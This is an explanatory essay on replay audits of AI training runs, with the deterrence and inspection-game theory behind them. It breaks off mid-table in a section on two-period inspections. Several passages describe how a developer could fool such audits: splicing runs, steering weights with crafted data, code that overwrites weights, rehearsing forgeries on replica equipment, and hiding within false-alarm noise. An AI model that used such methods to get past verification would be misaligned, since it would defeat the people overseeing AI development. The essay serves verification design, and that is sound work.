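# Inspection games and deterrence when replay audits of AI training runs miss some violations

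## What does a replay audit check, and what can it miss?

A replay audit checks how a developer trained an AI model. The developer keeps a record of the training, and an inspector recomputes a random sample of it to see whether the results match. Recomputing all of it would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector leaves most of the record unchecked and misses some false records. Whether such an audit can still discourage cheating depends partly on incentives. Arms control analysts have long studied such questions with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources chooses what to check and an inspected party chooses whether to break the rules. Economists have studied similar questions about fines and policing.

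The rules that replay audits would check are mostly hypothetical. A government might cap the computing power used to train a model, forbid certain training data (such as code for breaking into computers), or require companies to report their largest projects. Two rival states might agree to such limits, and each might want to check that the other complies.

A neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds the network one batch of data after another and adjusts the weights slightly each time, over thousands or millions of steps. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume the computation. A segment is the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints. To replay a segment, the inspector loads the checkpoint at its start, feeds in the same batches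 in the same order, and checks whether the computation produces the checkpoint at its end. Replay works better on short segments than on whole runs, because tiny hardware differences accumulate and two honest repetitions of a long run produce increasingly different weights.

The inspector also needs to know that the developer did not write the record after learning which parts would be checked. The developer can show this with a cryptographic commitment. It runs each checkpoint through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and gives the inspector the fingerprints beforehand. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the weights, but nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint, so the developer can no longer change the record.

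### One audit from start to finish

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a complete small-scale replay audit, meant for scientists who check one another's models. Before training, the developer posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, network design, settings and procedure. For every 50-step segment of training, the developer stores the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the final weights. After each pass through the data, the developer combines the fingerprints into a Merkle tree, which condenses them into a single value, and publishes that value.

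Next, the inspector draws segments at random. The randomness must come from something that did not exist when the developer committed, such as the next block on a public ledger. A developer who knew the draw in advance would compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that if the inspector draws a fixed total of ten segments and reveals them during the run, the developer can count them and fake everything after the tenth. The draw is safe only after the developer has committed to the whole run.

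For each drawn segment, the developer hands over the stored files, and the inspector confirms that they match the commitment. The inspector then reruns the 50 steps and measures how far the result lies from the recorded final weights, as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. A perfect match scores 0, and a segment scores 1 if the developer skipped the training and recorded the same checkpoint as both start and end. The inspector accepts the run if every score stays below a tolerance that allows for hardware noise, and raises an alarm if any score exceeds it.

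A replay audit checks only whether the record is true. To determine whether the recorded training obeyed the rules, the inspector examines the record to see what data went in and how much computing power the run took. A true record of a forbidden run would prove the violation, so a violator has to falsify the record, and a replay can expose the falsified segments.

A developer could forge a training run by splicing together segments of two separate runs, each of which replays perfectly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the discrepancy then appears only where the segments join, which a random sample will rarely include. They recommend instead running tests that take little compute on every segment. The simplest is to confirm that each segment ends where the next begins, which requires only the fingerprints.

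### The chance of drawing a faked segment

Suppose a run has N segments, the developer has faked k of them, and the inspector replays n different ones. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n segments out of N. The inspector misses every fake only if all n draws come from the N − k honest segments, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

The same formula appears, with different letters, in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which deals with tampering in compressed language models. The arithmetic is indifferent to what the pieces are. When n is small next to N, a simpler expression comes close:

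chance of at least one hit ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n.

The approximation is slightly low because it doesn't account for the fakes becoming a larger share of the remaining segments each time the inspector sets aside an honest one.

In a run of 1,000 segments with 20 fakes, one replay has a 2 percent chance of hitting a fake, and 6 replays have a chance of about 11 percent. An inspector needs 34 replays for an even chance, 108 for a 90 percent chance, and 138, or about one segment in seven, for a 95 percent chance (the approximation puts the last figure at 149). An inspector who replays fewer than one segment in a hundred will therefore usually miss this violation.

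The chance of catching a violation depends mostly on the share of the run that the developer faked. With 200 fakes among 10,000 segments, 6 replays still give about an 11 percent chance of catching at least one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing the further training of existing models, gives an example with 100 bad blocks in 1,000, where checking 10 blocks catches the tampering about 65 percent of the time. If only one of 1,000 segments is fake, the inspector must replay 950 of them for a 95 percent chance of catching it, which takes almost as much computation as redoing the run.

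These figures are the chances of drawing a fake. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the whole audit catches the violation. p can be lower than these figures because an inspector may draw a fake and fail to recognise it.

### Three causes of a miss

The most obvious reason an audit misses a violation is that it didn't sample any of the faked segments. Checking each segment more rigorously doesn't help, because it doesn't change the chance of selecting a faked one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the same point about stronger proofs in a similar scheme for checking a model's outputs. Only sampling more segments, or targeting the samples better, raises the chance of selecting a faked segment.

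A fake can also fall within the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues recorded one such case almost by accident. They faked the last tenth of 45 runs of a small image classifier and replayed ten segments of each. Twenty-two runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten draws landed on a fake. That happened in 47 percent of the 45 runs, compared with the 30 percent that the exact formula predicts. In the remaining run, the inspector drew a fake segment, the one in which training had stopped partway. Its first 35 steps were genuine, so it scored 0.58, within that run's tolerance of 0.65.

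Only one of the 22 misses was a tolerance failure, but that ratio does not reliably predict what future audits would miss, because the largest of these networks had 500,000 weights, tiny by current standards, and the forgery was crude. A capable forger would try to construct segments that replay correctly even though the training never happened as recorded. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to attempt this, including made-up data chosen to steer the weights, a doctored data order, and "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed beforehand. They also list defences, such as requiring the developer to use a verifiably random starting point and data order, but acknowledge that these are heuristics that a novel attack might defeat.

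Good forgeries lower the chance that an audit catches a violation. If the comparison exposes a fake only half the time it is drawn, the 20 fakes in the example count as about 10, and 6 replays catch the violation roughly 6 percent of the time instead of 11. If the comparison never exposes the fakes, running more replays won't catch the violation.

Finally, replay cannot catch a violation that ran on undeclared hardware, because it covers only declared runs. A company can submit an accurate record of a permitted run while it trains the forbidden model in another building. Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and establishing that there are no large undeclared uses. Replay does the first and helps indirectly with the second. Once an inspector has confirmed what a data centre's chips were doing, they can check whether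 enough chip time is left over for a violation, but this works only for data centres the inspector knows about.

Replay audits can therefore deter a developer from faking part of a declared run, because the inspector might select that part and the comparison might expose the fake. An inspector needs other tools against hidden chips.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to enforce AI rules with replay audits goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). He took the replay step from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues that let a model's owner show that they had trained it. Shavit's problem is harder because the inspected party knows the true record and might be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than the original run did. Researchers had already fooled Proof-of-Learning by the time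 he wrote, and he left a reliable replacement as an open problem.

Shavit's design adds two layers around the replay. In the first, software built into each AI chip interrupts it at random moments, copies the weights in memory and logs their fingerprint. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the logs and check for tampering. The owner must produce a training record that leads to each logged fingerprint. The two sides then replay parts of that record on an isolated cluster that both trust, so the inspector never handles the raw data. The second layer is a directory of who owns which chip, compiled by monitoring the few factories that can make them. The directory only partly solves the problem of undeclared hardware. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had already shipped, many without the security features the scheme requires.

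Shavit applies the same logic to sampling chips as to sampling segments. Detecting a violation with probability p takes roughly ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) inspections, where q is the chance that a single inspected chip carries incriminating evidence. Bigger violations use more chips, which raises q and reduces the number of inspections needed. For an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a detection probability of 90 percent, Shavit calculates that it would take about 24,300 chip inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 2,980 for Google's PaLM, which used eight times as much computing power.

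Later proposals keep sampled re-execution as one part of a larger system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes rerunning part of the declared work in a mutually trusted data centre. Baker and colleagues would replay training between randomly chosen neighbouring checkpoints, alongside other layers such as monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, devices on the data centre's network commit to fingerprints of the traffic as it passes, and the inspector later picks a random subset for re-execution inside the facility. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that none of this is ready for use. Baker and colleagues also expect that it will remain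 possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

Sampling looks promising only because Shavit assumes the inspected party is a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects to go on appearing compliant. The term comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, places it between two older models. Semi-honest parties follow the agreed procedure, while malicious parties may depart from it in any way, and protecting against them takes a lot of computing resources. A covert adversary may also depart from it in any way, but does not want to be caught. It can't avoid detection by refusing the audit, since Shavit would count a refusal as a sign of guilt.

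The assumption matters because a state that does not care about exposure will cheat under any audit, however thorough. Shavit's definition also does not specify how confident the party must be of escaping detection before it cheats, and with sampling it can never be certain. The deterrence threshold, the detection probability at which cheating stops being worthwhile, depends on what the party stands to gain and lose.

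## How can an audit that misses most violations still deter them?

Breaking the rules is a gamble for a developer. If the audit misses the violation, the developer gains something, such as a stronger model than its rivals have. If the audit catches it, the developer ends up worse off than if it had complied. A large enough loss can make the gamble a bad one even if the developer would usually get away with it, so an inspector may be able to leave most of a training record unchecked.

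### The deterrence threshold

Let G be the violator's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss from a detected one, both measured relative to complying and in the same units, such as dollars. As before, p is the probability of detection. Assume for now that the audit never accuses an honest developer and that the violator is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average payoff of a gamble and not about its spread.

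Complying then pays 0. Violating pays G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it pays

(1 − p)G − pL = G − p(G + L).

This falls steadily as p rises and reaches zero at the deterrence threshold,

p* = G / (G + L).

A party does better by violating when the chance of being caught is below the threshold p*, and by complying when it is above. At exactly p* the two choices are worth the same, and the usual convention is that an indifferent party complies. G + L is the difference in payoff between an undetected violation and a detected one, so the threshold is the gain G as a share of that difference. Doubling both G and L therefore leaves the threshold unchanged.

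If G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10 percent. In the earlier run of 1,000 segments, 20 of them fake, 5 replays give a detection probability of 9.6 percent, and violating is worth +0.04 on average. A sixth replay raises the probability to 11.4 percent and lowers the average value of violating to −0.14. So 6 replays deter this violator, although they miss the violation almost nine times in ten. A 95 percent chance of catching it would require 138 replays.

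The same run shows how quickly the work shrinks as the loss grows:

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Deterrence threshold | Replays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 34 |
| 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 9 | 10% | 6 |
| 19 | 5% | 3 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |

These counts assume that the violator has to fake 20 segments and that the comparison exposes every fake the inspector draws. If it exposes only half of them, deterring the violator in the example still takes a 10 percent risk of being caught, but the inspector needs 11 replays to create that risk. The counts also assume that the loss is nine times the gain, and a real penalty for an AI company or a state might not be that large.

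### When a caught violator keeps the gain

The loss is the difference between how the violator ends up and how it would have fared by complying, so it must account for anything the violator keeps. With AI models, that can be a lot. Shavit warns that once a forbidden run has produced a model, its owner can copy the weights undetectably. An inspector who orders the model deleted cannot tell whether a copy survives. The developer may also have already used the model to write software or train a successor.

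Let F be the penalty in such a case. The violator keeps G and pays F, so it ends up at G − F, and its loss is L = F − G. Putting this into the threshold gives

p* = G / (G + F − G) = G / F.

A violator gains G whether or not it is caught and loses F with probability p, so the expected value of violating is G − pF, which is zero when p = G/F.

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, letting the violator keep the gain after detection raises the threshold only from 10 to 11.1 percent. The effect is much larger with smaller penalties, and a penalty of 2 raises the threshold from 33 to 50 percent. If F is no larger than G and the violator keeps the whole gain, no detection probability makes violating worse than complying, even if the inspector replays the entire run.

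Most cases will probably lie in between. If the violator keeps a share s of its gain, the loss is F − sG and the threshold is G / (F + (1 − s)G). An inspector who reports quickly, before the developer has used or copied the model, keeps s low and gets more deterrence from the same number of replays. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes in a footnote that consequences have to come in time for deterrence to work.

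The kept gain is also why the deterrence condition appears in two versions. In the same draft, the likelihood of detection times the cost of getting caught must exceed the expected gain. The other version is p ≥ G/(G + L). The two agree if "the cost of getting caught" means either F, a penalty on top of a gain that the violator keeps, or G + L, the full drop from success to exposure.

A reader who puts L into the product gets the condition p ≥ G/L, which is too strict. In the standing example, this raises the required chance of detection from 10 percent to 11.1 percent, which does little harm. But if the loss only equals the gain, the condition requires certain detection when 50 percent would do, and the inspector wastes many replays. The opposite mistake is worse, because someone who uses G/(G + L) and enters the fine as L, although the violator keeps its gain, will set the replay rate too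 low. With a fine equal to the gain, they would conclude that a 50 percent chance of detection is enough, when even certain detection is not.

### Replacing detection with severity

The product version is the older of the two. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace the economics of enforcement to eighteenth-century writers, especially Jeremy Bentham, and credit the economist Gary Becker with first stating the problem formally. They start with the kept-gain case when detection is certain, where a person commits a harmful act if and only if the gain exceeds the fine.

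Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings in Y and the punishment is equivalent to a fine of f, the offender's expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U turns money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral offender U is just money, and the expression reduces to Y − pf. This is the G − pF of the kept-gain case. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds the condition that for a single offence Y must be less than f.

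Becker wanted the policy that minimises society's total loss from crime, not the one that stops all crime. He counted the harm from offences, the expense of catching offenders and the burden of punishing them. If behaviour depends only on pf, the probability of conviction times the size of the punishment, the state can halve p and double f without causing more offences, while spending less on police. Under this formula, it can keep repeating that step. Becker concludes that with risk-neutral offenders the total loss is smallest when the state pushes the probability of conviction towards zero and makes the punishment correspondingly large.

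Raising the penalty so that fewer replays are needed is tempting, because replays use scarce computing power and a fine costs little to collect. If the violator keeps a gain of 1 even when caught and faces a penalty of 10, the inspector needs a 10 percent chance of detection to deter the violation, which takes 6 replays. If the penalty rises to 50, the threshold falls to 2 percent, which a single replay provides.

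Becker saw reasons not to rely on harsher punishment to make up for a lower chance of conviction. Juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising the severity can lower the chance of conviction further. Some offenders may also enjoy risk, which changes the calculation. Becker accepts Bentham's maxim that a less certain punishment should be more severe, but only where the probability is already fixed. A state that can choose both the probability and the severity will often want to raise both for more harmful offences. American figures for 1960 fit this pattern, since more serious felonies tended to have higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

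Stigler's objection seems to me the more damaging one for a treaty on AI.

If small offences already carry the maximum penalty, no extra penalty is left to deter large ones. In Stigler's illustration, a thief who will lose his hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal $5,000. Likewise, if a treaty imposed its heaviest sanction for any false segment, a developer that had already falsified a little, perhaps to hide some forbidden data, would have less reason not to train a forbidden model too. Sampling still discourages further fakes somewhat, because they raise the chance of detection. But the penalty for small violations has to stay well below the maximum, so inspectors can't substitute harsher penalties for replays as much as the formula suggests.

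### Covert adversaries in cryptography

Aumann and Lindell made a similar trade-off, accepting less detection in exchange for more efficient protocols. They study parties who compute a joint result without showing one another their private inputs, as bidders might in a sealed electronic auction. They measure safety by a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. The honest parties must catch a cheater with a probability of at least ε times the probability that it manages to cheat. The requirement scales with the probability of cheating because a party may cheat only occasionally. If it plays honestly in 99 of 100 runs, no protocol can catch it cheating in more than 1 percent of runs.

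Aumann and Lindell then construct protocols that meet the definition. In the main protocol, the first party prepares an encrypted version of the program that the two will run together. Because it could substitute a different program, it prepares several copies, and the second party opens and inspects all but one, chosen at random. A single altered copy escapes detection only if it is the one left unopened. Two copies give ε = 1/2, and ten give about 9/10. Aumann and Lindell prove that a protocol with this kind of protection can be only a constant factor less efficient than a classic protocol that is secure only when everyone follows the rules.

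Their definition has no term for the gain from cheating or the loss on detection. They note that a party may weigh the risk of exposure against the benefits of cheating, and they leave ε adjustable for that reason. The product rule that the 2026 working draft attributes to them is therefore better understood as their ε combined with Becker's calculation. If a risk-neutral party forfeits its gain on detection, ε = 1/2 deters it when the loss is at least as large as the gain, and ε = 9/10 deters it when the loss is at least a ninth of the gain. The standing example reverses the second case, with a detection probability of 10 percent and a loss nine times the gain.

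Aumann and Lindell give three versions of their definition of covert security. In the middle version, a cheater may learn the other parties' secrets even when they catch it, whereas in the strongest, a caught cheater learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the middle version to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money. A replay audit of a finished run is closer to the middle version, because the forbidden model already exists by the time the inspector finds a fake segment.

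### Deterrence without prevention

Aumann and Lindell state explicitly that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. An audit at a 10 percent detection threshold does not rule it out either, since a party that cheats anyway succeeds nine times in ten.

This means a low replay rate can fail to deter if the inspector misjudges the developer. Suppose the inspector believes the gain is 1 but the developer values it at 2, with the loss still 9. The true threshold is then 2/11, or about 18 percent. The 6 replays no longer deter the developer, and the violation goes undetected 89 percent of the time. Running 138 replays would have deterred this developer too, and would probably have caught one that could not be deterred at all. Where a single violation would be catastrophic, that alone may justify the extra replays.

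A clean result from a small audit is also weak evidence that no violation occurred. An inspector who initially sees a 20 percent chance of a violation should still see about an 18 percent chance after 6 clean replays, and about 1 percent after 138. According to a table in the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the records are flawed. The draft describes sampling as statistically useful only with hundreds or thousands of checks. By the same arithmetic, 6 clean replays give 95 percent confidence only that no more than 39 percent of the records are flawed.

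That advice is consistent with the 6 replays in the example. An inspector needs hundreds of checks to learn from the record that a developer complied. With only 6, the inspector has to infer compliance from the developer's incentives, which may not reassure a rival government.

### Repeated violations

A violator that keeps cheating is likely to get caught eventually. According to Stigler, if the chance of detection is p for one offence, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 percent, ten independent violations carry a 65 percent risk of at least one conviction, and 22 carry a 90 percent risk. A developer that needs ten forbidden runs to get any benefit therefore faces a 65 percent risk of being caught, and a loss of little more than half the gain is enough to deter it.

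The result changes when the violator gains from each run separately, because it can stop early. In the earlier audit with 5 replays, suppose that detection in any run brings a penalty of 9 and also wipes out the violator's gains from the other runs. One violation is then worth +0.04 on average and two are worth −0.02, so the violator would cheat exactly once.

Stigler concludes that because risk accumulates with repeated offenses, criminals have a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums. Forbidden AI training may fit this pattern well, since one run can produce a model that its owner can use and copy for years. A developer that needs only one such model faces the 10 percent risk of a single violation, not the 65 percent risk that accumulates over repeated violations.

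The 65 percent figure also depends on each violation being caught or missed independently of the others. The inspector draws new segments each time, but the violator may reuse a forgery method, and a method that survived one comparison will probably survive the next. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of the verification equipment and use only the methods that have worked reliably.

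An inspector can also audit the same run repeatedly. Replaying six new segments a year from the same committed record would total 60 replays after ten years and give a detection probability of about 71 percent. But by then the developer will have used the model for ten years, so the threshold will have moved towards the kept-gain figure.

### Does the inspector need only one catch?

According to the working draft, guarding against a covert adversary takes far fewer resources than guarding against an openly hostile one, because random sampling needs to catch only one instance of cheating. An open attacker can fail and try again.

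A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that this works only if an alarm means cheating. The draft relies partly on "inspector agents", AI systems that judge whether someone used the hardware for a forbidden purpose, and the commenter expected them to raise false alarms. A cheater could then keep its irregularities within the range of ordinary noise and wait until repeated false alarms led the inspector to dismiss anomalies, without having to evade the samples.

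The objection is a good one, because only detections that lead to consequences count towards p. If 6 replays flag the violation 11.4 percent of the time but the inspector dismisses half of all alarms as malfunctions, the effective probability is 5.7 percent, which is below the threshold, so a violator again expects to gain.

Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that the chance of accusing an honest party must be negligible. Otherwise, a caught cheater could blame an anomaly in the protocol. Replay audits cannot guarantee this while hardware produces slightly different results each time an honest run is repeated. The draft acknowledges that a mismatch alone does not show what caused it. It proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that would end in a finding of either error or malice, but it leaves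 the design of that procedure open.

The commenter was discussing AI systems that judge purposes, which is harder than comparing two sets of weights, as a replay audit does. The inspector can at least test that comparison on honest training beforehand and measure how often it raises a false alarm.

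## Why do inspectors randomise, and does announcing the replay rate help?

The deterrence threshold shows how likely detection has to be, but it leaves out the inspector's reasons for checking. Replays use computing power, so an inspector who feels sure that a developer complies would rather skip them. But a developer who expects no replays would rather cheat. Inspection games model the two choices together.

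### A game with no settled outcome

In the smallest inspection game, the inspector decides whether to audit a training run and the inspected party decides whether to violate, each without seeing the other's choice. Assume for now that an audit always exposes a violation. As in the standing example, the inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one. For the inspector, suppose that an audit lowers its payoff by 1, that an undetected violation does 25 of harm, and that catching the violation undoes 20 of that harm. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first.

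| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
| Inspector does not audit | 0, 0 | −25, +1 |

In every cell, one side would gain by changing its choice. If the party complies, the inspector gains 1 by not auditing. Without an audit, the party does better by violating. Once it violates, auditing raises the inspector's payoff from −25 to −6. Under an audit, the party does better by complying, which returns both to the first cell. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could gain by changing its own strategy alone, so this game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning definite choices such as "always audit".

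The inspection game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A player will randomise only between options that are worth the same to it, since otherwise it would take the better one. Each side's probabilities must therefore make the other side indifferent between its options. In a textbook chapter, Rasmusen (2005) calls this way of finding the equilibrium the payoff-equating method.

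Let x be the probability of an audit. Because every audit here exposes a violation, x is also the detection probability, and the inspected party is indifferent when x equals the deterrence threshold G/(G + L), or 10 percent in the example. Now let v be the probability of a violation, c the cost of an audit, and B the benefit of catching a violation rather than missing it. Auditing costs c for certain and brings B with probability v, so the inspector is indifferent when

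v = c / B.

Here that is 5 percent. The audit probability depends only on the inspected party's payoffs, and the violation probability depends only on the inspector's. On average the inspector loses 1.25 and the inspected party gets 0, which is what it would get by complying.

Imperfect audits change the solution. If an audit exposes a violation only half the time, the inspector has to audit 20 percent of runs to create a 10 percent risk of detection. The violation rate also doubles, to 10 percent, because each audit is worth less to the inspector. If an audit's chance of exposing a violation is below the 10 percent needed to deter violations, even auditing every run won't deter the violator.

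*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses an arms control game in which verification costs nothing and never raises a false alarm. In that game the inspector can verify every time, and the state complies as long as the chance of detection exceeds the threshold. An inspector has a reason to skip some audits only if they are costly or, as Avenhaus also shows, if they can raise false alarms.

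An inspector can also save replays by auditing every run lightly. In the run of 1,000 segments with 20 fakes, 138 replays give a 95 percent chance of detection, so an inspector using audits this thorough needs to pick about 10.5 percent of runs, an average of 14.5 replays per run. Replaying 6 segments of every run gives a slightly higher chance of detection with fewer than half the replays. The thorough audit is wasteful because its later replays add little to a detection probability that is already high, although a large fixed cost for each audit could reverse the comparison. With light audits, the inspector still has to randomise, but over segments instead of runs.

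### Do larger penalties reduce violations?

If a government raises the penalty so that the loss L goes from 9 to 19, the audit probability falls from 10 to 5 percent. The violation probability stays at 5 percent because it equals c/B, which does not depend on L.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used a game between speeding drivers and the police to argue that harsher penalties do not reduce crime. A harsher fine deters drivers at first, but the police then find fewer speeders and patrol less, so speeding returns to its old level. Tsebelis accuses Becker, Stigler and others of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature. The chance of rain stays the same whether or not people go out, but the police respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis (1990) makes the same claim in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

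In the example, slightly more violations escape notice under the harsher penalty (4.75 per hundred runs, up from 4.5), and the inspector's average loss stays at 1.25. Rewarding compliance has the same effect as raising the penalty, and Tsebelis concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's payoffs instead. For instance, halving the cost of an audit would halve the violation rate to 2.5 percent, even though the inspector would audit no more often. On this reasoning, making replays cheaper would reduce cheating more than raising fines would.

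As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that studies of punishment had not firmly established a deterrent effect. This is weak support, because inconclusive studies are as compatible with a modest effect as with none. Laboratory experiments can test the prediction more directly.

The theoretical result also depends on the penalty having no effect on the inspector's payoffs. Avenhaus gives a case where it does. In 1997 the treasurer of Munich complained that the city's ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost in fines. In Avenhaus's model of the problem, the transport company keeps the fines. It should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a fare is 3, a fine 60 and a check 1.50, the company checks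 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent dodge the fare. Doubling the fine halves both figures. Here a larger penalty does reduce violations, because it makes catching a violator more profitable for the inspector. (The audit rate has the G/F form of the kept-gain case, since a dodger who is caught has still had the ride.)

Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, similarly object that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, especially in tax evasion. Others changed the structure of the game. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, lists several such replies, including the argument that repeated play or more players might change the results. In Spengler's own model, corruption needs both a briber and an official who returns the favour. Raising the official's penalty for returning the favour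 reduces completed corruption, while raising the briber's penalties increases it. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered his critics with two richer models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more than two strategies, and both gave his original result.

According to these replies, the effect of a penalty depends on how much the inspector gains from catching a violation. If fines funded an AI audit agency, raising them would probably reduce violations, as in Munich. Trade sanctions could increase violations, because a state that imposes them hurts its own exporters. If that harm halved the state's gain from catching a violation, the equilibrium violation rate would double from 5 to 10 percent, however badly the sanctions hurt the violator.

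### Announcing the audit rate

In the basic game, each side chooses without knowing what the other will do. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, let the inspector announce its audit probabilities in advance. The inspected party cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to break its word. This arrangement, called inspector leadership, requires the inspector to be bound by what it announces.

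Suppose the inspector in the example commits to auditing 10 percent of runs. Violating and complying are then both worth 0 to the inspected party. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves that, in two-by-two games of this kind, the party complies in the only equilibrium where each side's choice is still its best when the time comes to make it. If an indifferent party did violate, the inspector could announce a slightly higher rate and make compliance strictly better. According to von Stengel, Maschler had assumed that an indifferent party would do what suits the inspector, while noting that a slightly higher rate would work almost as well.

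Announcing the replay rate cuts the inspector's average loss from 1.25 to 0.10, and the remaining loss comes entirely from the audits. The inspector audits exactly as often as it would without an announcement, but the inspected party no longer commits violations. The inspected party still gets 0, so it is no worse off.

Committing to a replay rate first also makes a harsher penalty useful again. With a loss of 19, the inspector can announce 5 percent and still get full compliance with half as many replays. Tsebelis claims that his equations hold even when the police move first, but in his argument they cut patrols as soon as drivers stop speeding, so they have not committed to a patrol rate. If the announcement is binding, his formula for the violation rate fails, though his formula for the audit rate still holds. The dispute over whether penalties deter therefore depends partly on whether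 the inspector can stick to an announced rate.

An inspector unsure of the threshold should announce a rate well above its best guess. In the example, if the inspector announces 9 percent, the inspected party is certain to violate and the inspector loses 23.3 on average. If it announces 20 percent, it loses only 0.20. The 20 percent rate would even deter the earlier developer that valued the gain at 2, whose threshold was about 18 percent.

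Various international safeguards systems already announce their inspection procedures, according to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992). *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Canty, reports that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the announcements caused the compliance, because many of those parties may never have wanted to cheat.

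### Keeping the promise when nobody cheats

If the announcement works, every audit finds nothing. The inspector could then save money by quietly stopping the audits, and a developer who suspected this would start to cheat. Computer scientists call a version of this problem the verifier's dilemma. Von Stengel accepts that announcing a rate works only if the inspector can truly commit to it, since otherwise the inspector would respond to compliance by not inspecting.

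One remedy is to stop letting the inspector choose when to inspect. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device that determines whether there is an inspection in each period, with a probability that others can verify. For replay audits, the public random numbers from the first section could do this, if the two sides agree beforehand on the replay rate and on a rule for turning a number into a list of segments. Nobody then knows which segments will be replayed until the developer has committed to its record, even though everyone knows the rate from the start.

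The same draw also lets others check the inspector. Anyone with the number and the rule can work out which segments the inspector should replay, so it cannot skip an audit unnoticed. The developer is unlikely to complain about a missed audit, but a rival government that relies on the result has good reason to. Nobody can tell from the draw, however, whether the inspector replayed the segments properly or just recorded a pass.

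Paying for audits in advance would also help. If a treaty funds a replay cluster that the inspector may use only for audits, cancelling an audit saves little. But if the inspector can lend the chips out for other work, it will again be tempted to cancel audits. This is a real concern because AI chips are valuable.

The random choice must also stay hidden until it takes effect. Avenhaus found that Munich's ticket checks roughly matched the rate his formula recommends, yet the fines did not cover the costs, which they should have done in equilibrium. He suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. A developer would have the same advantage if it could tell from an inspector's preparations which week the inspector would audit.

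### One inspection for two periods

The first serious work on inspection games concerned arms control, and much of it dealt with inspections over time. According to Avenhaus, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies in the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the later history into three phases. Until about 1968, researchers concentrated on a nuclear test ban and paid less attention to measurement error. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then turned them towards accounting for nuclear material, where measurements are never exact, so the models had to include statistics. From 1985 they faced more intrusive treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, along with perceived failures of nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea.

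*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum by Dresher (1962), considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. In the game as Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it in *On the Inspection Game*, the inspected party knows how many inspections there will be and learns of each one as it happens. It may violate once, in any period, and the inspector catches it only by inspecting in that period.

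The simplest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Score a caught violation as +1 for the inspector, a missed one as −1 and no violation as 0, and let the inspected party's score be the reverse. The choices in the first period lead to these scores for the inspector:

| | Party complies in period 1 | Party violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
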